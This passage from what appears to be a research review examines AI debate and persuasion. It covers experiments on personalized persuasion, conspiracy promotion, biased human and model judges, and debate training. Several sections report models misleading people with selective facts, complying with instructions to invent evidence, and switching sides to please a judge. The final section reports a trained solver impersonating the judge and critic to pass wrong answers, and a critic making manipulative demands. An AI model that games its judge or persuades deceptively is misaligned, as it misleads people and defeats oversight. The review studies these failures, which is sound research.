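Economists have studied competing persuaders who face a much more capable listener. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) model several persuaders who each choose what evidence to produce, such as a survey or a trial, before anyone knows what it will show. The listener sees all the results, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses an action. The persuaders care which action she chooses and may want different ones.

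Their main result is that competition never leaves this listener with less information than collusion would, whatever the persuaders want, as long as each persuader can produce on their own any evidence that would add to what the others have provided. If any persuader lacks this ability, competition leaves her less informed in some cases.

When the persuaders' interests are directly opposed, as in debate, competition can reveal all the evidence. Suppose the car-ban judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the ban would help the city, and she votes for whichever side is more likely to be right. If the debate ends there, A, arguing for the ban, is certain to win. B should therefore propose a full survey that would settle the question, since it has a 30% chance of favouring B. If the judge's belief were 30%, A would have the same reason to ask for the survey. The losing side always stands to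 gain from more evidence until there is nothing left to find out.

This depends on how the judge turns her beliefs into a verdict. Suppose she instead voted for A with a probability equal to her belief, so that A had a 70% chance of winning without the survey. With the survey, A would win if it favoured the ban, which also has a 70% chance. Neither debater could gain by asking for the survey, so the judge might never see it.

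Other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The theory's listener gives each piece of evidence the weight it deserves, so an appeal that contains no information has no effect on her. She can also take in any amount of evidence without tiring, and the persuaders can produce it without effort or expense. But a human judge may be moved by a remark about her home town that tells her nothing new, and A may have to drop the survey to answer the remark.

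The theory also takes the listener's goals as given. A perfectly informed judge would know how the ban would affect air quality and trade, and would vote according to what she already cared about. Competing debaters have no reason to help her examine those concerns unless doing so would help one of them win.

### When identity appeals cancel or escalate

Debaters may keep making identity appeals even though opposing appeals cancel out, because a debater that stops is at a disadvantage. Suppose that in the logistic model A has a merit gap of 1, each debater can make an identity appeal worth 1.5, and each appeal diverts a quarter of the attention the judge would otherwise give to the merits. One appeal reduces the effective merit gap to 0.75, and two reduce it to 0.5. The table shows A's chance of winning.

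| | B makes no appeal | B makes an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no appeal | 73% | 32% |
| A makes an appeal | 90% | 62% |

A and B each do better by making the appeal, whatever the other does, so both make it. A's chance of winning then falls from 73% to 62% because the judge pays less attention to the merits.

This resembles an arms race, but the debaters have no shared interest in ending it because the game is zero-sum. The side with the weaker case benefits when the judge pays less attention to the merits, even if its own appeal is no better than its opponent's. If stronger appeals on both sides left the judge with only a quarter of her usual attention for the merits, A's chance would fall to 56%. The quality of the arguments almost stopped mattering in the polarisation experiment, which suggests that something like this can happen to real people.

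Opposing appeals can cancel out only if the debaters have an equal supply of appeals that work on the particular judge. If only one debater has a party cue that suits her, nothing cancels it. Having one model play both sides doesn't prevent this, because the imbalance comes from the judge and the question.

The debaters also need to be equally skilled. If A's appeal is worth 1 and B's is worth 1.5, A wins 62% of the time even when the judge gives the merits her full attention. Self-play helps because the same model writes both appeals, although it may have learned to appeal to one political side better than the other.

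Finally, the judge needs enough attention left to weigh the merits. A longer debate may not help, since the debaters can fill the extra statements with more appeals. In some experiments that Druckman reviews, framing effects weakened or disappeared when people thought briefly about their decision or explained it. But those experiments used equivalent descriptions of the same options, and the effects of party loyalty may be harder to reduce.

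Even when two opposing appeals cancel out completely, the judge may not have thought her verdict through. In the experiments, people who read two equally strong arguments held the same opinion on average as people who read none. Sniderman and Theriault's respondents returned to their principles, which is better than following whichever frame they heard last, but those principles may rest on habit, a false belief or the resentment of outsiders that a debater would have exploited. For example, a judge who already dislikes commuters might hear two appeals that offset each other, then vote for the ban out of that dislike. She would have resisted both debaters without thinking any harder about the ban.

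## Experiments with AI persuaders that know their audience

In the experiments on opposing arguments, everyone in a group read the same text. A trained debater could instead tailor its arguments to one judge's age, party or previously stated reasons. Experimenters have measured the effect of this personalization by giving personal information to some AI persuaders and withholding it from others.

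### What personal information adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. In the average condition, the conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

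The models received personal information in three ways. In the first, the researchers added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models on earlier conversations that had changed people's minds, about half of which came with the participant's age, gender, education, ideology, party and similar details. In the third, they trained a reward model, a program that predicts how far a reply will move the listener, and let it use the same details to pick the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies. Across the three methods, personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) and never added more than 1 point.

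If opinions varied as widely as in Jansson and Strimling's survey, where the standard deviation was about a quarter of the scale, 0.43 points would correspond to an appeal of 0.03 in the logistic model. That would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 51%.

A smaller experiment seemed to show a much larger effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly chosen side against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than in debates against a person who didn't have them. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive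 opponent in 64% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive.

The 81% combines the effect of personal details with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Isolating the effect of personalization requires comparing GPT-4 with the details to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributes that result to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49% increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from −3% to +128%. On the logistic scale, the appeal is worth 0.40, with a plausible range from about −0.03 to 0.82. The much smaller figure from the 2025 study in the UK lies within that range, so the two experiments do not strictly contradict each other.

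### Why the estimates differ

Other experiments on personalization also disagree, partly because they compare it with different things. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a series of experiments by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, every participant received messages fitted to their political preferences. A later analysis ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. But a fourth experiment included a group that received unpersonalized messages, and it found no significant difference between that group and the one that received personalized messages.

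Comparing a well-fitted message with a badly fitted one can exaggerate the benefit of personalization, as with the face-mask messages. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. In both, messages personalized for a different kind of reader did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalized messages beat generic ones in only one study, where the human writers addressed people from their own demographic group.

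The type of information an AI has about its audience may also matter. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no advantage when GPT-4 tailored political messages to people's demographic attributes. The psychologists Teeny and Matz objected that someone who cares little about her age or ethnicity has no reason to respond to an argument built around either. They recommended using personality traits or moral foundations instead. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result did not rule this possibility out.

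In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 participants and found that messages ChatGPT had matched to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than unpersonalized ones. Reinero and colleagues' results with climate messages also suggest that personalization helps. However, the models in the UK study gained very little from personalization, even though they often had participants' own explanations of their opinions, which can reveal more about their values than their age does.

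A persuader can also use personal information clumsily. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to set a budget for flood barriers in an invented city, then had an assistant based on GPT-5.4 argue against the experts' recommendation. It gave everyone the same counterarguments, but told some people that it would explain them in terms of their job or hobby. This personalization alone made the assistant less persuasive, as did a warm tone with praise and emojis alone. With both, the assistant was only as persuasive as the plain version.

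That experiment changed only the presentation of the arguments. A debater could instead use what it knows about the judge to choose different arguments, for example by telling a loyal resident about the market and an asthmatic one about exhaust fumes. Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did something like this, because its writing style hardly changed when it had personal details.

The format Salvi and colleagues used may also have made the choice of argument unusually important. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, whereas the models in the UK study could make many points and get responses to them. Those conversations could also reveal a good deal about people even when the models were given no personal information. Salvi and colleagues' participants revealed less about themselves because they were defending randomly assigned sides. If this explanation is right, information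 about the judge should help most when statements are short and the judge says little, as in many versions of AI debate, but nobody has tested this directly.

Learning from feedback does not explain the larger estimate for GPT-4, which was only told to "astutely use this information". The reward model in the UK study had learned from 56,283 conversations, yet personal details helped it less.

### Facts work better than moral reframing

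Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also compared styles of argument. They randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, the simplest of which was to be as persuasive as possible. Models with this plain instruction moved people 8.3 points, and those told to present plenty of facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Models told to use moral reframing did significantly worse than those with the plain instruction. So did models told to draw out the participant's views before arguing, as some canvassers do.

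These results are compatible with the survey experiments in which moral reframing by human writers worked. Those experiments usually compared a reframed article with an ordinary or irrelevant one. Here, the comparison was with a capable model that could use any argument, including a moral one. The instruction to reframe may also have left less room for facts, which may have reduced persuasion more than matching the participant's values increased it. A debater that learns from verdicts would have no such instruction and could combine facts with appeals to the judge's values.

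The instructions that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade better, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion across instructions was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so another feature of fact-heavy replies, such as an air of expertise, could be responsible.

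Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Letting the reward model choose replies made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the models moved people 15.9 points and made an average of 22 claims per conversation. Of those claims, 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

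The false claims seem to have been a by-product rather than the reason for the success. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This is mildly encouraging for debate, because a debater that gains nothing from falsehoods has little reason to risk an opponent exposing them. But a speech with 22 claims might contain six or seven false ones, and the opponent would have to find them, choose which to answer and leave room for its own case.

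### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who had good reason to persuade well. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy, and the best human persuaders could win £1,000. The last column of the table shows how many more points the AI systems moved people than each human group did.

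| Human persuaders | Number | Experience or preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | Roughly the best tenth of 1,154 entrants | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 4.6 |
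| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After using it, they made 54% more checkable claims but were not significantly more persuasive.

The AI systems lost their lead only when the researchers limited the length and speed of their replies. The elite debaters had taken 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When some AI systems were held to human length and speed, they persuaded people as much as the coached debaters did, and their claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in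 persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

Hackenburg and colleagues do not know why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the one point that a particular person cares about. In the second case, a debater could make up for not knowing the judge by mentioning the market, the exhaust fumes, the shops and the bus routes, and letting her respond to whichever matters to her. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, an error that a debater could exploit.

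Appealing to values gave the human persuaders no visible advantage. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. But the persuaders chose their own methods, so they may have used these with people who were harder to persuade.

The AI's advantage extended from survey answers to donations. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. When the researchers surveyed people from the policy experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human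 persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

None of these persuaders faced an opponent. If one model plays both sides of a debate, neither side can overwhelm the other by writing faster, so quantity should be less of an advantage. Both debaters would still have a reason to make more claims than the judge can check. A word limit would help with that, but it could also make it more valuable to know which single argument the judge will respond to.

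### Instructions to be accurate

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested telling a model to be truthful as a way to prevent false claims. This was part of four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued either for or against the theory. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

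| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

Without the instruction, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them, even though about nine in ten of the theories were false. This result counts against the idea that truth has a natural advantage in persuasion. It counts less against debate, because Irving and colleagues claimed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and nobody was there to refute the model.

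Telling the model to be accurate made it more effective at refuting the theories than at promoting them. Its success in promoting them fell by roughly two thirds, while its success in refuting them barely changed. In about 15% of the conversations where its task was to defend a theory, the model stopped promoting it, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. These conversations accounted for part of the reduction. In the rest, the model still had 64% of the standard model's effect.

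It did this largely by making true statements in misleading ways, such as stressing suspicious facts and leaving out their context. An AI told to be accurate could therefore still make the remark about suburban drivers. It could also appeal to loyalty without making any factual claim, for example by saying that a city should put its own people first.

A second AI conversation did more to undo the damage. After the experiment, the researchers told participants who had heard the case for a theory that the model had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. An opponent in a debate might have a similar effect, but a debate judge hears each side accuse the other and has to work out which one to believe, without researchers to confirm who is being deceptive.

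The fourth experiment used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even among the people it was told to convince. Developers can evidently build a model that resists instructions to mislead, but it is less clear that this resistance would survive training that rewards misleading arguments.

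Political identity did not reliably predict which participants the models could persuade in any of the four experiments. Participants had picked theories they were unsure about, so few had a partisan position to defend, and the result may not apply to a judge with firm views about the car ban.

### Choosing a side to suit the judge

The experiments on personalization gave models information about a person and measured how much that person's views changed. Carro and colleagues (2025) examined how such information affects what a debater chooses to argue. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and opinion questions, repeating and rewording each question. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers.

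Carro and colleagues then had each model choose which side to defend to a judge whose description they had written to conflict with the model's own view. For example, a model that put professional duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The researchers told the models that the goal was to convince the judge and win.

All four models often abandoned their own view for the side that suited the judge. They rarely did so when the instructions didn't describe her. Having an opponent had no consistent effect. Claude and Gemini switched sides more often in consultancy, where there was none, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

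The models can therefore infer from a description what a judge would favour, and act on it without being trained to. This is not necessarily manipulative, since they were instructed to win and a human advocate free to choose a side might do the same. But it could undermine the 2018 version of debate, in which both debaters choose their own answers. If both choose the answer the judge already prefers, neither argues for the alternative. Carro and colleagues avoided this by giving the second debater the opposite side. When developers assign the sides, a debater can use what it knows about the judge only to choose arguments, and this experiment did not measure how it does that.

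The study also did not show that switching sides wins debates. The debaters appealed to the judge described to them, but the verdicts came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was instructed to be analytical and objective.

Switching may even have lost the models votes. They won more often when they defended their own views, although GPT-5 rated their arguments for the opposite views as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues take the higher win rate as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. Another explanation is that the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, already agreed with many of the debaters' views. It chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues suggest that its prior beliefs played a substantial part.

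### Prompted persuaders and trained ones

Most of the persuaders in these experiments were ordinary models following written instructions. GPT-4 did not learn from its debates with participants in Salvi and colleagues' study, and Carro and colleagues' debaters did not learn from the judge's verdicts. The reward model in the UK study came closest to a trained debater, but it learned from thousands of people and did not keep learning during use. It also chose among replies written by another model, so it could not develop a new way of arguing.

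The small benefit of personalization in that study is therefore good evidence about a persuader that has a short file on a stranger, but much weaker evidence about a debater that faces the same judge in thousands of debates. Such a debater could learn from her verdicts that she distrusts statistics, dislikes commuters and is swayed by mentions of the old market, even if nobody told it her age or party.

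## Debate experiments with judges who already hold a view

A trained debater may learn a judge's leanings, but its opponent can still point out what those leanings have made the judge overlook. Testing how well this works requires judges who hold a view before the debate starts. In early experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), debaters argued about stories that only they could read, so the judges had no prior opinion. Researchers in two later studies chose or grouped judges by their existing beliefs. Both studies used questions with known answers, so the researchers could mark every verdict right or wrong.

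### Judges with opposing views of COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans about the pandemic and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who thought the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks. In each session, the judge read one of 121 factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, and said whether it was true. Then either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, or one copy argued for a side chosen at random. The judge could ask questions between rounds and judged the claim again at the end. The AI systems could cite web pages, including misinformation, but the judges had to rely on the systems' descriptions of them.

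The table shows how often judges were right before and after the 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Final answers were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The advantage was 15 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the second figure could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups, so the difference between them came from consultancy, which misled mainstream judges and, if anything, helped sceptics. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges ended up with the right answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

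Mainstream judges may have trusted a fluent AI with citations as they trust other experts, but the experiment did not test this. Other evidence suggests that trust in AI can bias a judge. Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers check GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. After researching the answers online, people became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. In a smaller preliminary experiment, people who could talk to a weaker model were right 69% of the time, and 73% if they also saw a one-turn debate. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by accepting its answers.

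Rahman and colleagues also ran regressions that allow for each judge's repeated sessions. The odds that a mainstream judge was right were 0.70 times a sceptic's odds in consultancy and 1.10 times in debate. Neither ratio differs reliably from 1, and the difference between them could also be due to chance (p = 0.13). The consultancy regression adjusted for whether judges were conservative, liberal or moderate, but the debate regression adjusted instead for whether they lived in a city, a suburb or the country, so it doesn't estimate how judges' politics affected their verdicts on debates.

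The claims may not have tested the judges' biases very hard. Sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges before they heard any argument, and many of the claims favour neither group's views, such as the claim that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. Judges who were at least 70% confident in their first answer may be a better guide to how debate would affect partisans. Those who were wrong corrected themselves in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancy sessions, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who were right gave up the right answer in 13% of debates and 27% of consultancy sessions, so debate helped confident judges mainly by misleading them less often than consultancy did.

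Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful, which may account for some of debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% within the debates does not depend on this comparison, but it was measured in unusually diligent judges.

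### Model judges with human personas

Rahman and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the claims in the role of each human judge, given a description of that person's age, education, politics, religion and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, these persona judges were right 77.3% of the time, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for the human judges. When the debaters also received the judge's description, the persona judges were right 78.5% of the time.

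Telling debaters the judge's politics and religion did not make the judge less accurate, which is mildly reassuring. The consultants' prompt in this version even told them to use the persona "to your advantage". But both debaters had the same description of the judge, so any appeals to it may have cancelled out, and nobody had trained them to find appeals that work.

The persona judges were more accurate than the people they played, which also made them poor imitations of those people. In debates, they agreed with their human originals 66% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o did without a persona (68%). Two judges who are right 78% and 70% of the time would agree in about 61% of cases even if their verdicts were otherwise unrelated. The personas therefore seem to have improved the model's judgement without reproducing much of the individual's.

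### Judges with mistaken beliefs about technology

Carro and colleagues wanted judges with weaker beliefs, so for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* they chose ten subjects that most people know little about, such as exoplanets, supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each of the 507 human judges took part in only one session. Judges first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific claims that fit those statements. In the supersonic example, one claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it merely funded research and gave up. Finally, the judges read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about the specific claims, and chose again.

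Of the 92 judges in the main debate condition, 41.3% chose the right claim before the debate and 57.6% after it. Among the 80 judges in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their confidence rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points after debate. The debate group happened to start lower, and its final accuracy was only 9 points above the consultancy group's, a gap that chance could produce in groups this small. The better evidence for debate is that 19 of its judges switched to the right claim and only four switched away from it.

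Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with the true general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the false one. The logistic model can separate the effect of the belief from whatever moved both groups. It converts each group's accuracy, *p*, to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The average of the two results measures judges' overall tendency towards the right answer, and half the difference between them measures the effect of the belief. Debate raised the overall tendency from −0.45 to 0.32 and reduced the effect of the belief from 0.93 to 0.54. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 50 judges, but they suggest that debate reduced the influence of prior beliefs without eliminating it.

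Another 89 judges read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original claim before the debate, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the effect is real, a good debate about one fact also corrects beliefs about related facts, and a bad debate might spread errors in the same way.

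### Voting and discussion among human judges

Some researchers have argued on theoretical grounds that juries would be harder to exploit than single judges. To test this, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 juries of three. The members of each jury had read the same debate but never met. By majority vote, the juries were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave confident judges more weight, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest figure for human judges in the study.

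Most of that accuracy came from the debates. In the two conditions that supplied many of these judges, people deciding alone were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so voting added only a few points. In groups where most members held the false general belief, weighted voting raised accuracy from 19.4% to 44.4%, which is still below chance.

Weighting by confidence worked because confident judges were right more often. Those who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time. The same may not be true in politics, since the polarisation experiment on oil drilling and the DREAM Act suggested that strongly held opinions can be the most partisan.

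Discussion did not clearly improve human judges' accuracy. In one condition, small groups of judges talked for up to ten minutes after the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by five points. In another, each person discussed the debate with two language models. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

### Model judges with assigned beliefs

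Language models already knew most of the facts in these debates, so Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows how often the models and the human judges were right about the specific claims before and after a debate.

| Judge | With the true belief | With the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
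| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |

Debate moved Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o towards the truth whichever belief they started with. It moved Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards the belief they had been assigned, so those assigned the false belief ended up more wrong. Claude's shifts were small, but the same pattern appeared in all seven experiments with several model judges. Qwen, a much smaller model, became less accurate with either belief. When assigned the false belief, it gave up most of the answers it had initially got right.

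One explanation is that a debate gives every judge a well-made argument for what she already thinks. Another is that the models were following their instructions, which were to answer from the assigned perspective and take it into account, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory. People hold beliefs without being instructed to, and the human judges with false beliefs improved more than any of the models did.

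Without an assigned belief, the five larger models were right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, which left little to correct. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The order of the arguments strongly affected the small open models. Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the correct argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. In Carro and colleagues' earlier debates on moral questions, when debaters took turns, the judge instead favoured the second speaker, who could answer the first.

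In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debate raised the accuracy of judges with the true belief from 91.2% to 97.1% and lowered that of judges with the false belief from 10.9% to 3.9%. Discussion among the judges then more than reversed both changes, bringing accuracy to 84.7% and 15.3% respectively. This happened because judges conformed to the majority. Those in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 54% and 5%.

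Moving towards the majority improves accuracy only if the majority is right. The researchers gave the majority the true belief in half the panels and the false belief in the other half, so the changes cancelled out and overall accuracy stayed at about 50%. Requiring agreement lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%. In seven-judge panels that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, though the effects of the models and the personas cannot be separated in this design. If a panel like the uniform ones judged the car-ban debate, the verdict would depend largely on who was chosen for the panel.

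### From factual beliefs to values and politics

A false belief about supersonic aircraft is much easier to correct than a political loyalty. A debater can mention Concorde, which carried passengers faster than sound from 1976, and the judge has no reason to mind being wrong. The COVID-19 claims are closer to politics because Americans' views of the pandemic often followed party lines, but those claims also had correct answers. Both studies therefore show that debate can help people who hold mistaken factual beliefs, but neither measures its effect on judges whose values or loyalties decide the verdict.

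The debaters also had little opportunity to exploit the judges. The researchers instructed them to win but did not train them on the verdicts, and trained debaters might behave differently. In both studies, the debaters did not know what the human judges believed, so they could not choose arguments to suit a particular person. Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify the debaters' tactics. Both models identified the use of conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates, and rarely identified stories, attempts to build rapport or appeals to empathy.

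As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have had people decide the winner of AI debates on moral or political questions. Carro and colleagues left such questions out and plan a separate study that would measure bias and fairness instead of accuracy. A model judged their earlier debates on moral dilemmas. A model also judged the political debates of Elbouanani and colleagues, in which the models' preference for left-wing speakers persisted through repeated exchanges.

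The closest study with human judges is *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026). It used 192 debates about government intervention in health care, immigration and welfare in the UK, 144 of them between two AI systems. The debaters were 13 students and nine AI systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. The 3,234 judges read pairs of short excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker. All nine AI systems ranked above every student. But when Robinson and colleagues applied formal rules of argument, under which a speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing its own, the AI systems did much worse and the students were competitive.

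On a political topic, then, sounding persuasive was not the same as arguing well. The experiment cannot show whether readers favoured their own side, because the two speakers in each pair always argued from the same political side. A conservative reader, for example, never had to choose between a conservative and a left-wing speaker. Readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, and some of their disagreement may have been political.

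## Training experiments on what models learn from trying to win over a judge

Several groups have trained models on judges' verdicts, instead of only instructing them to win, and published what the models learned. The judges had no political party, so any conclusion from the results about appeals to a judge's identity is an inference.

### Debate training on mathematics problems

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. On its own, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, after which a weaker system was supervising a stronger one. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not to set the debate reward.

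Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% when the judge read the solution alone, 74.7% when it also read a critique, and 77.3% when the correct answers set the reward. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between judging the solution alone and rewarding correct answers, or about 45%, which is a modest gain from a handful of training runs. More importantly, accuracy without a critic fell after its peak as training went on, even though the judge kept giving higher rewards, while accuracy with a critic stayed close to its peak. Developers training a model on questions like the car ban couldn't track accuracy to decide when to stop, so they would need a method that doesn't get worse with more training.

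Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did so about 90% of the time. In one transcript, it gave a wrong answer to a problem about the order in which a secretary types letters, then wrote that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find the argument easy to follow. The judge accepted the answer. Over the course of training, the judge's own evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

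### What the critic learned

Adding a critic stopped the impersonation, but the critic developed tricks of its own. In some critiques it identified steps the solver had really skipped. In others it quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and these quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Kenton and colleagues also describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which the critic demanded that the judge reject a solution for a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

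Instructions did not prevent this. The judge's prompt told it to ignore persuasive language, and one version of the critic's prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. This critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told to attack. The reward could also override bad instructions. A solver told to give convincing wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems correctly. A rule against mentioning the judge's party might therefore fail if mentioning it helped a debater win and breaking the rule carried no penalty.

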